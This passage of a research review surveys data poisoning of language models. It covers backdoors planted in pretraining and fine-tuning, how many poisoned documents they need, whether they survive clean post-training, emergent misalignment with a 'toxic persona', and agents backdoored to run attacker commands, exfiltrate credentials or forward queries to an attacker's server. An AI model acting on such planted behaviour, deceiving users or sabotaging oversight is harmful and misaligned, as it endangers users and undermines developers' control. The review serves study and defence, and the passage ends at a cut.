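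There was no sharp threshold for how much poisoned data was enough. In one setting, four training runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, even though they ended with almost identical training loss, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its data.

Clean examples did keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. In pretraining, clean text always vastly outnumbers the poison, so an attacker gets this concealment without extra effort.

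A minimum of 750 examples is roughly ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch to German, which suggests that complicated behaviour takes more data. The comparison is imperfect because the model, the training method and the standard of success all differed. The trigger was also subtler, a change of year rather than an odd phrase. Settling the question would take an experiment that varies only the behaviour. There is even less evidence from pretraining, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that an agent sometimes ran a harmful command after pretraining that included only about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' runs.

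The amount of poisoned data needed can depend as much on the trigger as on the behaviour it sets off. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the examples for a web-browsing agent, a trigger of 100 random tokens worked only 8.4% of the time, while a meaningful passage worked 98.2%. An attacker who picks a random string so that ordinary tests are unlikely to set off the backdoor may therefore need much more poisoned data.

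### False claims and general damage

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone may have to compete with many clean documents that state the truth. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. They found that this increased harmful content by 4.8%, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The 2,000 poisoned articles cost $5 to generate, not including the cost of getting them into anyone's training data. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review.

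The poison in this study had no trigger, and its effect was modest even with eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. This result alone cannot show whether the effect depended on the number of poisoned articles or on their share of the dataset. In a dataset ten times larger, an attacker would need 20,000 articles for the same effect if the share matters, but still only 2,000 if the number does.

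How well a false claim takes hold also depends on how plausible it is. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with as many ordinary web documents. The invented documents all supported one false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Plausible claims usually took hold, and the model also relied on them in related tasks. But even with this many documents, claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, remained fragile, and the model could often spot the error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

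*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to believe 40 false facts at once. The model believed 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Since 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, this suggests that false beliefs take more data than simple backdoors. But this experiment and the one by Slocum and colleagues both used fine-tuning, so neither shows how many documents an attacker would need among the billions in a pretraining set.

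If competing documents make false claims harder to plant, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs should depend on how much clean data there is about the subject. A lie about a little-known company might need few documents, while one about vaccines would have to compete with a large body of accurate text that grows with the dataset.

For general damage, percentages remain the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The increase in perplexity, relative to a model trained without the poison, approximately followed a power law:

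relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

The values of C and a changed with the model's size and the stage of training, but in each case the damage depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. An attacker who wanted to make a model worse at everything would therefore need more poisoned data for a larger dataset.

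## Can noisy or harmless-looking data change a model too?

A model can learn from errors that nobody planted. Large datasets contain photographs with the wrong label, captions that belong to another picture, and web pages that a crawler saved as gibberish. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how such mistakes in pretraining data affect the tasks people later use a model for.

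The researchers pretrained a standard image network on two datasets, spoiling between 0% and 30% of the examples in each. In ImageNet they changed labels at random, and in YFCC15M, a collection of captioned photographs, they swapped captions between pictures. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output for each new task, which takes little compute and is a way to adapt someone else's model.

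On 14 tasks, the classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of pictures. Average performance on these tasks rose with 5% or 10% noise, then fell with more. When the kinds differed, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches, any noise lowered performance, and more noise lowered it further. A company that tests a base model only on pictures like those in its own training set could therefore mistake a noisy model for a better one, and discover the weakness when customers send in unusual pictures.

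The researchers traced both effects to the network's features, the numbers it computes for each picture. They measured how evenly these features vary in different directions, using the entropy of their singular values σ:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ ÷ Σσ

Each singular value gives the amount of variation in one direction. Slight noise raised the entropy, so the features varied in more directions and gave the classifier more information to use. With heavier noise, the extra directions mostly recorded the noise. Meanwhile, the strongest direction's share of the variation fell, a change that earlier research had linked to poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. When the team reshaped the features of the cleanly trained network as a check, its performance on familiar kinds of data rose to about that of the network trained with 5% noise. A follow-up, *Impact of Noisy Supervision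 in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), found that noise also hurt performance on unfamiliar data when the developer adapted the model with LoRA, a common type of adapter.

Random gibberish seems to do little harm to language models. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pretrained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text mixed with random tokens. The models' prediction loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. A likely reason is that gibberish never looks like the start of an ordinary sentence, so learning to continue it hardly interferes with predicting ordinary text. A wrong label on an ordinary photograph, by contrast, contradicts the correct labels on similar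 photographs.

But loss can be a poor guide to later performance. When the researchers drew the noise from a narrower range of tokens, loss on clean text was lower than with fully random noise, yet average classification accuracy fell to 69.8%. The drop disappeared when they used a slightly more complex classifier.

### Catastrophic inheritance

Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, a position paper, group noise with other flaws in pretraining data that can harm the products built on a model. They include duplicated text, test questions that have leaked into the training data, rare subjects with too few examples, and toxic or private material. The paper defines the inherited harm as a function of both stages of training:

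harm = g(downstream data, f(pretraining data, model, pretraining method), downstream method)

Here f produces the pretrained model and g measures the damage after someone adapts it. The formula does not specify either function, so it can't predict how much harm a given flaw will do. It does show that the same flaw may matter in one product and not in another.

The position paper's examples vary in how clearly they show that a flaw was inherited. The link between data and output is fairly direct for Stable Diffusion, which could produce material similar to the images of child sexual abuse that researchers found in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train it. GPT-3.5 was 18% less accurate on medical questions in languages other than English. A shortage of training text in those languages is a plausible cause, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not released the training data. The paper also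 warns that fine-tuning may hide an inherited flaw without removing it.

### Emergent misalignment

These flaws make a model less accurate, or lead it to reproduce material it has seen. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that flawed training data can also change how a model behaves on subjects the data never mention. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A model is misaligned when it pursues or promotes things its developers and users would not want, such as harming people.

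The controls suggest that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about the assistant, which is careless or hostile if it slips a flaw into a customer's program but helpful if it supplies an example for a class.

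In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned models on each set, then asked them 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Both kinds of wrong answer caused misalignment in every field, and correct answers did not. One model, trained on bad advice about cars, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer would find them harder to spot.

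The rate of misaligned answers varies widely between studies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports 17% to 35%, depending on the model and the subject of the training data. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a 14-billion-parameter model reached 40% while 99% of its answers remained coherent. Researchers use different questions and standards for what counts as misaligned, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that the usual tests do not properly separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Comparing a model with one trained on correct answers is therefore more informative than any single rate.

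### Why narrow training spreads

The best-supported explanation is that the model already contains the character it adopts. During pretraining, it learns to imitate many kinds of writers and speakers, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Making one of these characters more prominent is an easy way for training to make bad code or bad advice more probable, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

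To test this, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", had been most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them misbehave less, so the component is at least partly a cause of the behaviour.

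The team also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers it had written itself. The earlier models had learned from another model's answers and could have picked up hints of a bad character from the wording, but a reward is a number and carries no such hints. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

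Soligo et al. (2026) help explain why a model trained on bad advice about cars does not learn to give bad advice only about cars and stay polite about everything else. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, they found that this narrower solution exists, but they had to add a special penalty to the training to reach it. General misalignment fitted the training data better and was harder to disrupt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence that the character exists before any harmful fine-tuning, because it identifies the relevant part of the model at that stage.

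The explanation is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different subjects misbehaved in different ways, and that no single component matched any model's full pattern of behaviour.

### Data that contain nothing harmful

Training examples need not be false or harmful to change a model's behaviour if the model can infer a character from them. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 American names that are no longer in use. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. In another experiment, they trained a model on the good aims of the Terminator in the second film (abstract reprinted in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, Schneier on Security, 2026). When told that it was the year of the first film, in which the Terminator is the villain, the model adopted the villain's aims. It had learned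 a backdoor although no training example showed either the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, an Anthropic study, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small research model while passing an automated screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the screen, and it succeeded with enough attempts.

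The researchers call the test deliberately one-sided. An outside attacker could not normally practise against a developer's own screen, and Anthropic uses the screen alongside other defences. The experiment shows that a dataset can pass such a screen and still do harm, but it does not estimate how hard this would be without the practice or how often it might happen by accident.

### How clean data can sharpen a backdoor

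A developer might instead test a suspicious dataset by training a model on it and watching for bad behaviour, but this test can miss poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned examples have almost no visible effect alone but create a backdoor once the developer mixes them with clean data.

In one of their experiments, the researchers put a particular first name at the start of each of 600 requests for a bird and paired the requests with the old bird names. They then fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, and asked them general questions. With the poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of the answers to prompts with the trigger name had a 19th-century character. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names asked for birds and received names still in use, the rate rose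 to 72% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma. It stayed low for users with other names.

This happens because each poisoned example contains both a question about birds and the trigger name, so either could explain the old-fashioned answer. Training tends to favour the explanation that requires the smaller change to the model. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this is the question, because the whole task is a much larger signal than one name. Adding the trigger name to a general question then has little effect, since the question is not about birds. The clean examples pair bird questions with modern answers, which rules out the question as the explanation and leaves the name.

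Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. It predicts the strength L of the behaviour when the trigger appears in an ordinary conversation:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, if they match it exactly. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the model gives:

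| Poisoned examples | Matching clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6% |

The last row shows that clean data cannot make up for too little poison. If the 100,000 clean examples were unrelated to the task (q = 0), L would stay at 3%.

The experiments broadly follow this pattern. In one, the poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers that a model had written under instructions to answer in German. Training on these lists alone never produced German answers, even when it ran for as many steps as training on the largest mixture. With 100,000 clean lists added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present. Adding general instruction data had no such effect in this experiment or the one with birds. But the formula does not explain why Gemma learned the German behaviour from poisoned lists alone once there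 were about 50,000 of them.

A test with handwritten digits shows more exactly what the clean data change. The researchers put a small white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. Even without clean images of those digits, the classifier almost always labelled patched images of 0 to 4 as 7. But it did so for only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried the patch in training. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that figure to 60.5%. The poisoned images had created a backdoor on their own, and the clean data extended it to other digits. In a case like this, a developer who tested a model trained only on the poisoned data might still find the backdoor by trying inputs similar to the training examples.

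This differs from Souly and colleagues' experiments, where the poison worked regardless of the amount of clean text, and from *SilentCall*, where clean examples mainly kept the backdoor from activating without its trigger. In those studies, each poisoned example directly showed the behaviour the attacker wanted after the trigger. Clarke and colleagues studied behaviour the model must carry over from a narrow task to ordinary conversation, so it matters more which feature the model links to the behaviour.

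The effect also appeared with misaligned behaviour, though less strongly. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating under an instruction that asks for cheating, hoping it will behave well without the instruction. When all 970 training examples showed cheating of this kind, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth did and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%. The researchers reported each run at its worst point in training, so a finished model might misbehave less.

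### From small experiments to widely used models

Of these effects, emergent misalignment has the strongest evidence in a widely used model, because Wang and colleagues produced it in GPT-4o. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model on one narrow set of bad examples could plausibly get the same result. A few errors in a large, mixed dataset seem less likely to cause it. In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong (1,500 examples), but only once insecure code made up 75% of its dataset (4,500 examples). Both counts are much higher than a simple backdoor needs. The experiment does not show whether the number or the share of bad examples matters, because the researchers never varied the size of the dataset.

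Even when only 5% of the examples were bad and the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests, its "toxic persona" component became noticeably more active. More realistic training had mixed effects. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived users more often and were more likely to sabotage oversight. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

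The evidence on dilution is much narrower. Clarke and colleagues tested language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, built the poisoned datasets themselves, and almost always trained adapters rather than the whole model. They did not test pretraining. In their fine-tuning runs, extra clean data began to weaken the backdoor once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average. Poison from the web would usually be at least that sparse in pretraining, so the effect is more likely to matter when a developer combines fine-tuning datasets from several suppliers. This could happen without an attacker if one supplier's examples shared a bad habit and a distinctive feature, such as a template, that the others lacked.

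Emergent misalignment is also easy to reduce, at least on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%. But Clarke and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models given this kind of corrective training still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad examples.

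## Does a developer's later training remove the poison?

A model poisoned in pretraining still goes through the developer's post-training before anyone uses it. If that training is clean, it might overwrite the planted behaviour, much as further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia. Experiments have produced different results on how often this happens. Much seems to depend on whether the clean training involves the planted behaviour at all.

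The best-known early evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave, for instance by repeating a hostile phrase, when a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But they planted it by fine-tuning the models on a large amount of malicious data, which an outsider who can only post text on the web could not do.

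Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports experiments that planted the hostile phrase in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the phrase from one of the larger models but failed on two others, which differed only in the data or the optimisation algorithm used to plant it. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the phrase in all three, but further training to remove the pirate talk brought it back, so a backdoor that has stopped working may still be in the model.

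In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave the models clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks used a trigger, which made the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth made the model favour certain products or false facts whenever the subject came up.

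All of these except compliance with harmful requests left a measurable effect. Gibberish was the most durable, appearing on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. However, Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from a clean model as survival, so even a small effect qualified.

### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poison from pretraining could make a finished agent take a harmful action. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then turned each model into an agent that answers requests with commands for a computer to run. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program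 at any time without poisoning the model again.

All the post-training data were clean. Fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, plus 15,000 safety examples. Preference training then used about 9,400 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks.

The team tried two kinds of trigger. The ordinary string was any file path containing one company's name, which could easily appear in a request from that company's staff. The rare string was an odd run of characters that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads.

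The attack seldom worked immediately after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor emerged. Preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed it. With the ordinary string, the attack success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates at the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

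These percentages come from a generous way of counting. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command, on the grounds that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. If every answer has the same chance q of containing the command, then:

chance of at least one hit in 32 = 1 − (1 − q)^32

A backdoor that worked in only 2% of answers would therefore succeed on 48% of prompts. The paper's appendix also gives the rate for single answers, and the last column below applies the formula to that rate.

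| Trigger | Parameters | At least one hit in 32 | Single answers | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 20% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 98% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | nearly 100% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 44% |

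The formula gives higher figures than the team measured because the chance of setting off the backdoor varies between prompts and between trained models. With the rare string, only 10.5% of prompts ever drew the command from the largest model, but those prompts drew it in about 17% of answers (1.8 ÷ 10.5). The single-answer rate is the better guide to the risk of a single request, and it is still about one in two for the largest model with the ordinary string.

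Each figure is an average over three training runs, which varied a lot. With the ordinary string, the 1.7-billion-parameter runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model's advantage is clear for this trigger, since even its lowest run reached 87.9%. For the rare string, the ranges overlap, so the effect of size is less certain.

The two triggers also came with different tasks, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Prompts with the ordinary string asked for help setting up software, where downloading and running a program is natural, while prompts with the rare string were about unrelated tasks. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers after post-training. But those tests did not include setup requests with an innocent file path, so they don't show how closely the models had tied the command to the company's name. Models trained without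 poison did not produce the command on any prompt.

The backdoor nearly vanished with much less poison. None of the five models trained with 250 poisoned documents produced the command, although 250 were enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, one 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual answers.

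### Why stated rules outlasted sample dialogues

The results above all come from poisoned documents that state a rule. For example, a note about a routine software fix mentions in passing that a certain path now calls for the command. The team also tried sample dialogues where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The dialogues look much more like the situation the attacker is aiming for, but they worked far less well. At 4 billion parameters, they ended at 3.2% with the ordinary string, compared with 92.7% for the stated rules. With the rare string, they ended at zero.

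The researchers suggest that a dialogue teaches the model a way of responding, and that clean fine-tuning can easily replace it because the training data consists of conversations about similar tasks. A document that states a rule teaches the model something more like a fact. Clean conversations show the agent how to use commands but don't contradict that fact, so the agent can still act on it later.

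They did not test this explanation, and the format of the dialogues may have mattered too. An outsider would not know how a developer marks the turns of a conversation, so the team wrote the dialogues in 32 public formats and left out the one the agent would use. The success rate was already close to zero in the first test after fine-tuning, so the behaviour may never have carried over to the new format, leaving little for clean training to erase. The stated rules also came in more styles, 50 instead of 20.

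Poisoned dialogues can be enough to implant simpler behaviour that survives later training. Zhang and colleagues used dialogues for all four of their attacks, including some in formats that differed from the finished model's, and the backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived almost intact.

### Experiments in which the poison faded

Graf and colleagues used comment-like text to shift the brand preferences of small models (65 million to 1.3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. To measure the effect, they compared the probability each model assigned to an answer favouring the attacker's brand with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the brand names swapped.

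With 0.1% poison, the shift towards the attacker's brand, in percentage points relative to a clean model, was:

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it in later training. The poison in this table was formatted as a conversation, with labels for the user and the assistant. When the team removed the labels, which made the text look more like a real comment, the largest model kept none of the preference.

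Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found an even sharper decline for a backdoor planted in supervised fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then brought the rate close to zero in all four models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, both with direct training on pairs of answers and with reinforcement learning using a reward model.

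The backdoor survived when the preference data were also poisoned. In the version with a reward model, poisoning the preference data alone almost never worked, but poisoning both stages worked in the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The second stage in these runs was either clean or poisoned, so none of them tested whether a backdoor that had been switched off could be switched on again. The closest test had three stages, with clean preference training between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned reinforcement learning, and the later poison failed to bring the backdoor back. The pirate experiment is better evidence that a backdoor can survive while hidden.

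### Explaining the disagreement

One explanation is that clean training mainly removes behaviour that its examples contradict. Zhang and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues, and the team that built the command-line agents all took safety examples from the same public dataset, which favours harmless answers to harmful requests. In the first two studies, the backdoor that disappeared was the one that made models comply with such requests. The same kind of examples did not remove the agents' backdoor, presumably because learning to refuse harmful requests does not affect which command an agent associates with a file path.

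An experiment without any attack fits this explanation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave 6.9-billion-parameter models extra documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, which made up about 1% of the pretraining data. They then had the models choose between a safe and a harmful action in invented situations. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model that had read about good behaviour chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without extra documents. The model that had read about bad behaviour was slightly worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. In some runs, bad examples had a more lasting effect when Tice and colleagues added them only late in pretraining.

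The fading of brand preferences is harder to explain by opposition, because the clean examples were not chosen to correct them. A preference without a trigger may be easier for later training to remove, because it affects answers to the ordinary questions that fill a chat dataset. But the product preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted also had no trigger, and they survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

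The variety of the poison may also have affected how well it survived later training. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of brands, so filling 0.1% of the training data meant showing the largest model each text more than 10,000 times. Zhang and colleagues had about 4,000 texts covering 100 comparisons, and the agents' poison came from about 500,000 combinations of topic and style. A model trained repeatedly on the same few texts may learn something narrower, which fine-tuning can remove more easily. None of the three teams tested the effect of variety separately.

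The results on model size may be compatible. Graf and colleagues measured how much of an effect remained, while the figures for the agents cover only the backdoor's strength after fine-tuning. Its strength before fine-tuning is unknown, because the models could not yet hold a conversation. The 4-billion-parameter model may have learned a much stronger backdoor than the smaller models did and then lost at least as large a share of it.

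Model size was also confounded with the amount of training per parameter. Every model saw 100 billion tokens, about 167 per parameter for the smallest but only 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter throughout, so their larger models saw more text and more poison. The stage of training also mattered in experiments by Halder and colleagues, although they measured general damage rather than backdoors.

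The agent experiments also hint at this. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, with about a tenth as many poisoned documents, reached 20.8% with the rare string, compared with an average of 4.0% for the same size of model in the main experiment. The 20.8% came from a single run, so it could be luck. To separate these explanations, someone would have to plant both a brand preference and a backdoor in the same models and measure each before and after the same post-training.

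Commercial post-training is also far longer than the agents' training, which had 200 tasks for reinforcement learning and skipped the midtraining stage that many developers now use. More clean training might weaken the backdoor further, but Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations and still found clear traces of pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tended to keep the model close to where it started. If so, more reinforcement learning may do little to remove a behaviour that the new tasks never elicit.

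### When clean training rewards the backdoor

Clean training can even make a backdoor stronger. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would sometimes send the user's question to an attacker's server and use the reply in its answer. After fine-tuning, the model did this at most 0.2% of the time, which a developer could easily miss. They then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions, rewarding correct answers.

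The attacker's server returned correct answers, so the model scored better on the rare occasions when it contacted the server, and training made it do so more often. Qwen3-8B never contacted the server on the training questions during the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so almost every time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, reached a rate of about 98%. On unfamiliar questions, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku.

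A version with a trigger was harder to notice. The researchers picked a phrase common in public multiple-choice datasets, so it would come up often enough during training to be reinforced. Haiku forwarded about 73% of unfamiliar questions that contained the phrase and about 7% of those that did not.

This requires more of the attacker than posting text on the web. The server has to stay reachable throughout the developer's training, and the training environment has to let the model use the internet. The server also has to give better answers than the model can. In the experiment it held the correct answer to every training and test question, which an attacker could manage only if the developer trained on public datasets. When Lai and colleagues used less poison, the same reinforcement learning did not amplify the planted habit, so the habit must also be strong enough to start with. The command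 planted in the Qwen3 agents did not help with their tasks, so it earned no extra reward in reinforcement learning.

The server's replies could also change the answers the model later gave without the server's help. When the replies included a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer and an instruction to copy it, Qwen mentioned that brand in 68% of its answers about printers, up from 7%. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement but kept forwarding users' questions.

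## Does the poison pass to models built from a poisoned one?

Once a developer releases a model, other people can build on it in two ways. They can download its weights, also called parameters, and train or modify them further, or they can train a different model on its answers, which is called distillation.

There has been evidence for several years that poison can pass through a model's weights to models built from it. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues found in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* that a backdoor in a pretrained language model could survive fine-tuning for a new task. *BadEncoder* (2021) showed that a backdoor in a poisoned image network reappeared in classifiers built on top of it.

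However, older results don't always hold for current models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran a range of published attacks under the same conditions. Attacks that edit weights directly had less effect on recent open-weight models than on earlier ones. One type of backdoor failed entirely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had found that it spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models.

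### Fine-tuning a poisoned coding model

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a developer turns a poisoned model into an agent that fixes software bugs (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). They trained three open-weight Qwen models to send a file of passwords and keys to an outside server whenever they read code containing a certain comment.

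The researchers then simulated an unsuspecting developer. They fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 clean recordings of successful bug fixes, then trained it for 150 steps with reinforcement learning on other bugs. The attacker in this scenario knows what kind of agent the developer is building but never sees the developer's data.

To measure the backdoor, the team gave each model 100 unfinished coding sessions that contained the trigger and counted how often its next action was to send the file:

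| Parameters | As released | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. With 100 sessions, one percentage point is a single session, so the small differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. In a second test, with the trigger as early in the session as possible, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The researchers do not know whether that would happen again.

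Reinforcement learning also had less chance to change the models, because it ran for a twentieth as many steps as fine-tuning, at a hundredth of the learning rate. The clean tasks never triggered the planted behaviour, so the agent lost no reward for it.

More fine-tuning helped, but mainly when the data were new. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on the same recordings, the attack success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then trained it for a further 3,100 steps on 4,871 recordings it had not seen, and the rate fell to 2%. The new recordings were of failed attempts to fix bugs, so their content, and not only their newness, may have lowered the rate. The results suggest that a company with a small dataset can't make up for it by training longer on the same examples.

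The surviving share also varied a lot with the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's datasets partly overlapped, the attack still succeeded after fine-tuning 40% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest one, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. Yet the data used to plant the backdoor shared only two complete recordings with the developer's fine-tuning data.

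The result for the largest model deserves less weight because planting the backdoor badly damaged the model. It fixed 101 of 300 bugs in a standard test before the attack and only 20 afterwards, so a developer comparing base models would probably have rejected it. The two smaller models fixed none of the bugs even before the attack, so their scores could not fall.

### Why part of the backdoor survives

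Zhan and colleagues explain the survival with an approximation for a single step of clean training:

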